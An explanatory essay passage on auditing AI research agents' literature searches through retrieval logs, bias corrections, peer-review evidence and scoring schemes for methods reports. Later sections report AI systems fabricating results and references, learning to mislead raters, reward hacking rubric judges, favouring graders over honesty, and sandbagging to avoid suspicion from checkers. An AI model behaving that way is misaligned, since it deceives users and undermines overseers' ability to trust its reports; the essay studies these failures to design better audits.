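| Opened and left out | Subtract the pages cited after opening | 8 − 5 = 3 |

The model never has to write these numbers, so it can't put 24 in the wrong row.

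Other parts of the diagram still depend on judgement. The log shows that the agent opened three pages without citing them, but not why. It also can't show that the six cited pages describe only four trials, or that two addresses lead to the same article. Finding this out requires reading the pages, which the model usually does in an ordinary AI answer.

The software could make the model's reasons easier to check by requiring the model to give a reason whenever the agent rejects a page, and by recording the time. If the model writes "trial lasted one week" for trial E, a rater can look up the length in the stored copy. Even if the reason is true, the model may have rejected the trial because of its result, which it had also seen.

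Some products for review teams already generate the diagram. Paperguide's *Systematic Review Overview* describes software that builds one automatically from the user's review, and Elicit advertises "audit-ready" reporting for PRISMA 2020. These are the companies' own descriptions. The task is easier for these products than for a general assistant because a review team makes its decisions inside the software, one record at a time.

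### Existing formats and products

Developers can use existing standards for these logs. W3C PROV, a standard for recording where data came from, has three basic categories: entities (data), activities and agents. In the standing-desk search, a web page would be an entity, opening it would be an activity, and the model would be the agent. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to AI agents. OpenTelemetry, a set of conventions for software logs, has standard fields for a query's text and the documents it returned, with a score for each.

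AI companies already give developers much of the necessary information. OpenAI's web search tool reports when a model searches, opens a page or looks for text within one. Developers can also request a list of every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. But the search record only "usually (but not always)" includes the queries, so developers can't count on a complete list of them. OpenAI's *Deep research* describes a similar list of the searches and other tool calls behind a report.

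Anthropic divides the information between two tools. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, opening a page returns its address, its text and the time of retrieval. The text may come from an outdated saved copy, so the recorded time doesn't prove that the live page had the same text then. The 2025 example in Anthropic's *Web search tool* includes the query and each result's address and title, but the content of the results is encrypted. With this record, a developer could show that the model received a result for trial E, but not what the model read about it.

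Developers who build products on these tools can therefore assemble much of the log, but their users may see only the citations. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a framework for AI systems that do scientific research, displays each run as a timeline of queries, results, hypotheses, reviews and code changes. A second AI agent can answer questions about the run. It can read the saved files but can't change them or open web pages. This protects the evidence, but it also prevents the second agent from looking for a trial the first agent never found.

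Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) that records like these show what a system ran but not why a claim is correct. They propose linking each claim in a report to the evidence for and against it. An audit would then measure how many claims have links, whether the links are sound, whether the report discloses contradictions, and how much work it takes to check.

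A log can also mislead readers about which sources matter. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sources that influence an agent from sources that support its claims. For example, a headline about healthy offices might lead an agent to search for the benefits of standing desks, but the headline is not evidence that the desks work. The log would show the headline before the search, and a careless auditor could count the headline as support. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found few reports of logs protected against tampering.

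### Correcting for one-sided reading

A log can also help a rater estimate what an agent would have concluded from a fairer sample of documents. Suppose a collection contains ten documents about standing desks. Five support them and score +1, and five oppose them and score −1, so the average is 0. The agent picks a supporting document 80% of the time. The documents it reads will therefore have an average score of:

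0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

*Search Shapes Conclusions* adapts a standard statistical correction for samples like this. The correction gives more weight to documents the agent was less likely to pick. Each document's weight is 1/(*N* × *p*), where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *p* is the probability of picking that document.

Here the agent picks each supporting document with a probability of 0.16 (0.8 divided by five) and each opposing document with a probability of 0.04. The weights are 1/(10 × 0.16) = 0.625 and 1/(10 × 0.04) = 2.5. The weighted average is:

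0.8 × 0.625 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × (−1) = 0

This answer is right only as an average over many searches. Suppose the agent makes five picks and can pick the same document twice. There is a 41% chance that exactly four picks support the desks, which gives a corrected average of 0. There is a 33% chance that all five do, which gives 0.625, and a 20% chance that only three do, which gives −0.625. A rater with one log wouldn't know which of these had happened.

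The researchers' full method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), reduces these swings. Before the search, a statistical model predicts the score of every document in the collection, including those the agent will never open. The log then corrects the predictions:

estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) Σ (*Yₜ* − *mₜ*) / (*N* *pₜ* *sₜ*)

*m̄* is the average prediction for the whole collection and *K* is the maximum number of picks. For the document picked in round *t*, *Yₜ* is the actual score, *mₜ* is the predicted score and *pₜ* is the probability of picking it. *sₜ* is the probability that the search reached that round. CESS then applies only part of the correction, such as half, because a short search gives a noisy estimate.

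The correction doesn't work for documents that the agent had no chance of picking, so CESS gives a range instead. If *ρ* is the share of the collection that the agent couldn't reach and *θ*₊ is the average score of the rest, the true average lies between:

(1 − *ρ*)*θ*₊ − *ρ* and (1 − *ρ*)*θ*₊ + *ρ*

The lower figure is the average if every unreachable document scores −1, and the upper figure is the average if they all score +1. If the agent couldn't reach 20% of the collection and the rest average 0.3, the range is 0.24 ± 0.2, or 0.04 to 0.44. The evidence favours the desks even in the worst case. If the agent couldn't reach 30%, the range would be −0.09 to 0.51, and the evidence could be for or against the desks.

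### How well the correction works

The researchers tested CESS on the public research agent and 36 debate topics described earlier. Because the agent searched a fixed collection, the researchers could record its probability of picking each document. This table gives the results after the agent had read two documents in each of 216 runs. "Wrong direction" means the estimate and the true average fell into different categories (positive, neutral or negative).

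| Estimate | Average error | Change when the ranking was reversed | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.573 | 0.585 | 49% |
| Prediction alone, ignoring the search | 0.240 | 0 | 33% |
| CESS | 0.229 | 0.075 | 31% |

Compared with the average of the documents read, CESS reduced the error by 60.1% and the effect of the ranking by 87.2%. But the prediction alone reduced the error by 58%, so the log of what the agent read added very little in this test.

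The log mattered more on 200 questions from medical reviews, where the agents read four documents. CESS reduced the error by 9.2% and the effect of the ranking by 39.4%. The prediction alone had an error of 0.257, compared with 0.174 for averaging the documents read, so the improvement depended on combining the two. When the researchers applied the correction in full, the error rose to 0.189, probably because a correction based on four documents is noisy.

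In a longer test on debate topics, with up to ten documents per search, a simpler method had a smaller error than CESS (0.243 compared with 0.310). The simpler method moved the average of the documents read three-quarters of the way towards the average for other questions, and needed no selection probabilities. CESS changed less when the ranking was reversed, but it pointed in the wrong direction 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the simpler method and 42% with no correction. A large gap between the corrected and uncorrected averages could be a useful warning that an agent's reading was lopsided, but these results are too mixed to justify replacing an answer's conclusion with the corrected one.

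CESS also requires the rater to know every document in the collection and the probability that the agent would pick each one. Ordinary web searches provide neither, because nobody has a list of every relevant page on the web and the scores search engines assign to documents are not probabilities.

The researchers partly answer this with a simulation, in which probabilities estimated from visible features of the ranking gave an error of 0.057, about the same as exact probabilities. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both versions applied only 5% of the correction, so wrong probabilities could do little harm. A developer could instead have its software open some results at random and record each result's probability of being opened. That would provide real probabilities for the results the search returned, but not for the rest of the web.

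Even a perfect correction recovers only the average of the collection, which may not be the right answer. With equal weights, the seven standing-desk trials would score (4 − 3)/7, or about +0.14, in favour of the desks. Weighting them by number of workers showed slightly more pain with standing desks, because the three unfavourable trials were the largest. The method allows other weights if the rater sets them in advance, so someone still has to judge how much each trial should count.

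The corrected averages are a poor measure of whether a change to a search engine makes agents' reading more one-sided. CESS is meant to remove the effect of the search, so two searches of the same collection should get the same corrected score even if one agent read only favourable documents. The researchers confirmed this problem in 4,800 further runs, where the difference between corrected averages was only weakly related to the measured effect of changing how the agent chose documents. To measure the effect of a search engine change, developers have to run the agent with both versions and compare what it read.

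### What happens after a page opens

A log entry for an opened page doesn't show that the model read the whole page. With Anthropic's fetch tool, Claude can write code that filters a page before reading it, and the tool cuts off text beyond a limit set by the developer. If the code kept only the paragraphs that mention "pain reduction", the model might not see the paragraph about the 12 standing-desk users who gave no final score. The log should therefore store both the original page and the text that reached the model.

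The model can also misreport text that it did receive. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where mistakes arise in three research systems that divide work among several agents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, only 3.8% of the snippets copied from web pages had a mistake, compared with 70.8% of the sentences in the notes that another agent wrote from the search results. These mistakes include missing citations as well as false statements.

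Hirsch and colleagues found that the orchestrator, which writes AI-Q's final report, introduced 84.7% of the mistakes, and about 31% of those were hallucinations. A log of opened pages could be accurate and still contain no evidence of these mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues could trace them because they had each agent's inputs and outputs, so a log for this kind of system should include those too. They used a model to classify each mistake, and it matched human judgements on 76% of 50 sentences.

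Their results also suggested a way to reduce the problem. They told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and gave it snippets from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. With these changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%.

### What never enters the log

A retrieval log doesn't record what a model draws from its training. Claude doesn't use the fetch tool for general questions that don't refer to a particular page, and OpenAI lets models decide whether to search. If the log is empty, a reader can at least tell that the answer came from the model's training. Answers that combine training with retrieved pages are harder to detect. Software could flag every claim that doesn't match a page in the log, and the assistant could label these claims as uncited. But a model's training might already lead it to answer that standing desks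 work, and it might search only for a page to cite. The log could then look the same as one from a genuine investigation.

A log also can't show what the agent would have found with a different query. A librarian can see from the log that no query contains "sit-stand workstation", but has to run the search to learn whether that term returns another trial.

### Contracts, copyright and privacy

Some contracts forbid developers from keeping a full log. For example, Google offers a service that bases Gemini's answers on Google's search results. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit developers from analysing these answers or using software to collect the links in them. Developers may store the text of an answer for up to two years for a few purposes, such as showing users their chat history, but not for an independent audit.

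The terms allow developers to store the answers for as long as the law requires, so a law requiring retrieval logs could override the restriction. Google could also provide logs itself, since it already stores prompts and outputs from this service for 30 days, partly for debugging.

Keeping copies of web pages raises copyright problems, especially if the developer publishes them. The developer could publish the pages' addresses and hashes and show the copies only to auditors. If it can't keep copies, an auditor could compare the logged hash with a hash of the current page. This works for a journal article that rarely changes, but it may fail for a news page, which may be updated many times a day.

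The log can also reveal private information about the user. Someone who asks about standing desks might mention a spinal injury, and the agent might include it in a query. To protect this information, Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each entry with a separate key. The developer can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand, and the auditor can confirm that those three are unaltered without reading the others. But this protection depends on the developer's cooperation. A court that obtained the key for a whole batch of entries could read everything in the batch.

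## Could raters audit these reports?

A retrieval log can expose a false methods report only if someone compares the two. Medical journals have long relied on a similar check, in which peer reviewers look for missing details in a manuscript and editors ask the authors to add them. Several randomised trials have tested whether such checks improve the published article.

### Adding a librarian to peer review

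*Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types* (2025) reports one of these trials, which Rethlefsen and colleagues ran on 400 systematic reviews and similar manuscripts. *The BMJ*, *BMJ Open* and *BMJ Medicine* sent these to peer reviewers in 2023 and, for half the manuscripts, also invited a librarian or information specialist to review the methods. Assessors who didn't know which group each manuscript was in then judged the revised versions on four PRISMA-S items and on the ROBIS domain that covers finding and selecting studies.

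The invitations made little difference to the revised manuscripts. The share of adequately reported searches was 4.4 percentage points higher in the librarian group (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 10.7), and the risk of bias in the searches differed by 0.5 points (−13.7 to 14.6). But the journals rejected 98 manuscripts in the librarian group and 70 in the other, a difference of 13.8 points (3.9 to 23.8).

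The librarians may therefore have helped editors reject weak reviews without helping authors improve them. If so, the remaining manuscripts in the librarian group should have looked somewhat better even if their authors changed nothing. No improvement showed up in the 166 manuscripts that authors had revised and resubmitted, so either the rejections had little to do with the quality of the search or the improvement was too small to detect.

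*Perspectives of Librarians and Information Specialists on Conducting Methodological Peer Reviews* describes a survey of the librarians who took part in the trial. Two-thirds believed they had influenced the editor's decision, which fits the trial's results. 59% believed they had influenced the authors' revisions, but the trial offers little support for this. Lack of time was the main obstacle to reviewing again.

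### Reminders and expert checks

An easier approach is to tell ordinary reviewers what to look for. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials of this. Journals emailed some reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often leave out, and asked them to check each one. One trial covered clinical trial results, for which the reporting standard is CONSORT, and the other covered trial protocols, for which it is SPIRIT.

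The reminder emails had no clear effect on the 421 articles the journals published. Articles on trial results adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers got the reminder and 66.6% when they didn't. For protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%.

Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, examined the reviewers' comments to find out where the reminder had failed. Reviewers had followed it, asking for clarification on 21.1% of the items with the reminder and 13.1% without it, a gap of 8.0 points. Many of those requests concerned manuscripts that the journals then rejected, and the gap among published articles was 4.2 points. Authors ignored or mishandled almost half of the requests. For requests that led to adequate reporting, the gap was 2.6 points.

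An expert who checks the manuscript item by item seems to do better. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a researcher who specialised in reporting guidelines checked eight CONSORT items in 12 manuscripts and sent the authors precise requests, with examples of good wording. These manuscripts reported on average 1.43 more of the eight items than 12 manuscripts that had only the usual peer review (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. This was a very small trial at one journal, although Speich and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which expert reviewers also improved reporting.

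Endorsing a standard appears to achieve little on its own. Blanco and colleagues summarise mostly observational research in which journals recommended a guideline or required a completed checklist, without the effect they wanted. Reporting improved markedly when editors checked the manuscripts. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* describes a trial at journals that endorsed CONSORT but didn't require the checklist. Speich and colleagues report that the trial's online tool for authors made no difference either. For PRISMA, the evidence is observational, and Koffel and Rethlefsen found no clear link between a journal's endorsement of reporting guidelines and reproducible searches.

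Raters of AI answers have one advantage over these reviewers. An author can ignore a reviewer's request, but when a developer trains a model on raters' scores, every score affects the model. That makes it more important for the scores to be right.

### Reviewers who could see the code and logs

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reviewers judge full research papers written by AI agents. In the ResearchArena project, three agents each ran their own experiments and wrote 39 computer science papers. An AI reviewer developed at Stanford scored all 117 papers from 0 to 10 using only the manuscripts. A second set of reviewers could also read the code, logs and result files.

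These second reviewers were also AIs, the same three agents that had written the papers. Each scored all 117 papers, including its own. Human researchers from the project, working in pairs, then checked every paper and its files for results that didn't match and references that were invented or wrong.

| Agent that wrote the papers | Average score, manuscript only | Average score, with files | Papers that didn't match their files | Papers with false references |
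|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Scores fell for all three agents once reviewers had the files, a drop Zhang and colleagues describe as sharp. But the reviewers changed along with the evidence, and they differed widely in strictness. Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. The manuscript-only reviewer averaged about 4.9, so scores would have risen if Kimi Code had been the only reviewer with the files. The drop is therefore poor evidence of what the files added.

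The human audit is better evidence, because a reader can't detect most of these mismatches from the manuscript. In one paper, Claude Code reported testing 87 programs, but the paper's files supported only 20. In another, Kimi Code wrote the benchmark results into the code and generated its "measurements" by adding random variation to them.

The AI reviewers didn't always use the files well. With the files, they lowered the Kimi Code paper's score from 4.40 to 2.67. They lowered the score of the paper that claimed 87 programs only from 5.60 to 5.33, although their instructions made a mismatch between a paper and its files grounds for rejection. Another paper by Claude Code, whose score also fell from 5.60 to 5.33, closely resembled an earlier study that it neither cited nor compared itself with. Reviewers couldn't have discovered that omission from the files.

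These papers were about experiments rather than summaries of evidence. A methods report on a literature search should be easier to check because it contains fewer numbers and the log has an entry for each one.

### What raters prefer when they don't check

Most people who rate AI answers see citations but neither a log nor a list of exclusions. In about 12,000 votes collected for *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people tended to prefer answers with more citations. Each voter had asked a question, read answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search, and picked the better one.

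For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. They then estimated how the numbers of supporting and irrelevant citations related to the odds of winning. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters seem to have given almost as much credit for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones.

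These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure. An experiment supports part of the finding. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 303 people to see answers with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant links, and others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, but they trusted answers with relevant links most.

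Ding's participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, which doesn't fit the pattern in Search Arena. This may be because they rated answers one at a time, while Search Arena voters compared two side by side and could easily see which had the longer list of citations.

Ding and colleagues also recorded whether people checked the citations, which only meant holding the mouse over a link to see its address. People did this for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations, so even a quick look removed the trust that a random citation otherwise added. These were casual users in March 2024 who had no particular reason to be careful.

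Researchers can give hired raters a reason to check citations. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes instructions that tell raters to check whether each citation supports the claim and warn them against favouring long reports or long lists of citations. At least three people compared each pair of reports, and the researchers discarded pairs without a majority preference.

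Experts who follow such instructions still have limited time. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts chose five to eight central claims in each report and checked their citations. When they ranked three reports by overall quality, they agreed with one another only 55% of the time. They also started from claims in the report, so they would miss a contrary trial that the report never mentioned.

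### How many exclusions to check

A rater who has the full file of exclusions can check a random sample. The first PARIS run gives a realistic size, since its curator agent rejected 238 records outright. Suppose ten of those rejections were wrong and an auditor checks 30 of the 238. The chance that the sample contains at least one mistake is:

1 − C(228, 30) / C(238, 30) ≈ 75%

C(228, 30) is the number of ways to choose 30 records from the 228 correct rejections, and C(238, 30) is the number of ways to choose 30 from all 238 rejections. If only one rejection was wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 30/238, or 13%, chance of including it.

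| Wrong rejections among 238 | Chance of finding one by checking 30 | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 61 |
| 1 | 13% | 227 |

Checking 30 records would take about 45 minutes, and checking 227 would take more than five and a half hours, at the 89 seconds per record that Huotala and colleagues cite. Checking a sample is therefore a practical way to find out whether an agent screens carelessly, but it is unlikely to turn up the single trial that would reverse an answer.

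Even if the auditor finds no mistakes in a sample of 30 records, as many as 21 of the 238 rejections could still be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Those figures assume that the auditor recognises every mistake. Single screeners in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues kept 86.6% of relevant studies. An auditor with the same sensitivity would have a 69% chance of catching at least one mistake if there were ten, and an 11% chance if there were only one.

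Auditors can improve these odds by checking the rejected records most likely to be mistakes. Suppose a separate program picks out the 60 that come closest to meeting the criteria, and all ten mistakes are among them. Checking 30 of those 60 at random would almost certainly find at least one. If there were only one mistake among the 60, the chance of finding it would be 50%. The agent shouldn't choose the 60 itself, because it could label a contrary trial "clearly off topic" and keep it out of the sample. The auditor should also check a few of the other 178 at random in case the program missed any mistakes.

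A developer has a further advantage over a reader because it can audit many answers. If each of 50 answers contains one wrong rejection among 238, checking 30 of the rejected records from each answer would almost certainly find at least one error, and would find about six on average. The developer would learn that the agent has a problem, even though the audit would miss most of the mistakes.

### When a false report pays

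These odds matter more if a developer uses the audits for training. Suppose a false methods report earns a model an extra reward *g* because it looks more thorough. The auditor detects it with probability *p* and then deducts a penalty *L*. On average, the false report pays if:

*g* > *pL*

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward, so if false reports scored higher on average, they would become more common even without deliberate reasoning by the model.

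Suppose each report receives a score between 0 and 1, and hiding one contrary trial raises that score by 0.2. If the auditor has a 75% chance of noticing, a penalty of 0.27 is enough to cancel the advantage. If the chance is 13%, the penalty has to exceed 1.5, which is more than the maximum score.

Very large penalties cause problems when auditors make mistakes. If they wrongly penalise a share *f* of honest reports, the false report has a higher expected reward than an honest one whenever *g* > (*p* − *f*)*L*. With *p* at 13% and *f* at 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5, and one honest report in 20 would receive it. A model could then learn to avoid questions with borderline studies, or to report as little as possible about what it excluded.

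There is evidence that a model trained on people's approval can end up misleading them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to answer questions about long passages, using rewards from a second model that imitated human judgements. After the training, people who had three minutes to check an answer approved more of the model's answers, although hardly more of them were correct.

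With one version of the reward, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to select or invent favourable evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. In a separate programming experiment, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models are now very old. The time limits were also tight, but three minutes is probably more than many raters would spend on a methods report.

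### Rewarding items on a checklist

Developers now often train models with rubrics, which break a good answer down into separate criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a standard formula for the reward:

*R* = Σ *wₖsₖ* / Σ *wₖ*

Here *sₖ* is 1 if a judge, usually another model, marks the answer as meeting criterion *k* and 0 if not, and *wₖ* is that criterion's weight. Turning PRISMA's items into such a rubric would be simple.

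Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show what could go wrong in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small models on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) to decide which criteria an answer met. Every 25 training steps, they asked three leading models to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

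With the weak judge, the share of this new credit that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise over time. So a better judge helped a great deal, but the trained model still received some unearned credit.

In 36% of the cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out. A judge could make both mistakes when checking a report against reporting standards. If an item asks for every database and the date of each search, a lenient judge might accept a list of databases with no dates. Kataoka and colleagues' test of PRISMA checking, in which one model accepted about half of the omissions, suggests that this would happen often.

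Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem that a better judge didn't solve. Strong judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but those without it preferred the answers the model gave before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. These models didn't search for sources, so the results may not fully apply to research agents. But PRISMA is largely a list of things that should be present, and the models made their gains on this type of criterion.

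*Rubric Dropout* randomly removes some rubric criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for finding and repairing flaws in the rubric before training starts. Neither remedy would expose a false methods report unless at least one criterion required the judge to check the log.

### Models that consider the grader

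A model may also act on its beliefs about what its grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because an honest model and a model that is only trying to please an honest grader behave the same way.

To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

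| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing graders reward finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version gave much more weight to the grader than the earlier one did. Both came from a run without safety training, so a released model might behave better. The task was also unrelated to searching for evidence.

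If research agents behave the same way, their methods reports will be accurate when they believe graders compare reports with logs, and less accurate when they believe graders mainly reward finished work. This is a reason to run real audits during training, since the 9% figure shows how strongly such a belief can favour honesty. But agents that behave well under audit may not do so in ordinary use, where they may have no reason to expect a check.

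An agent that knows what auditors look for could also avoid their attention. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic document about Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Auditors should therefore choose their sample after the agent submits its report, so that the agent can't be careful only with the records they will check.

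### Completeness or agreement with the log

How a developer scores methods reports determines which kind of report a model learns to write. Suppose the assistant that answered the standing-desk question must report four numbers. The table compares an accurate report, a false one that makes the search look more thorough, and a brief one that gives only the first number.

| | Log | Accurate report | False report | Brief report |
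|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different pages found | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Pages opened | 8 | 8 | 24 | Not stated |
| Pages left out after reading | 3 | 3 | 18 | Not stated |
| Pages that failed to open | 1 | 1 | 0 | Not stated |
| Score for completeness: numbers given / 4 | | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Score for accuracy: matches / numbers given | | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Score for both: (matches − mismatches) / 4 | | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

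The accurate report and the false one get the same completeness score. A rater who is impressed by 24 opened pages might prefer the false report. The accuracy score penalises the false report but gives full marks to a brief report that contains almost no information. The last score ranks the accurate report first, the brief one second and the false one last.

Software can calculate the last score for every report, so the chance of detecting a false number is close to 100%. The penalty then only has to be slightly larger than the gain from misreporting, instead of the much larger penalty that a 13% chance of detection would require.

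A report can match the log even when the search was poor. An agent that opened one page and said so would get full marks. If the developer also rewarded the number of pages opened, the agent could open pages and ignore them. A fairer test would score the search by its relative recall, the share of trials found by earlier reviewers that the agent also finds.

A model could also move its exaggerations to places the software doesn't score. It might report all four numbers correctly and then write that it had "thoroughly reviewed the literature". Neither Mahmoud's team nor Højmark's trained a model on methods reports, so it isn't clear how often this would happen.

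If the software fills in the numbers from the log, the model gains nothing by changing them, and raters can spend their time checking the reasons for exclusions.
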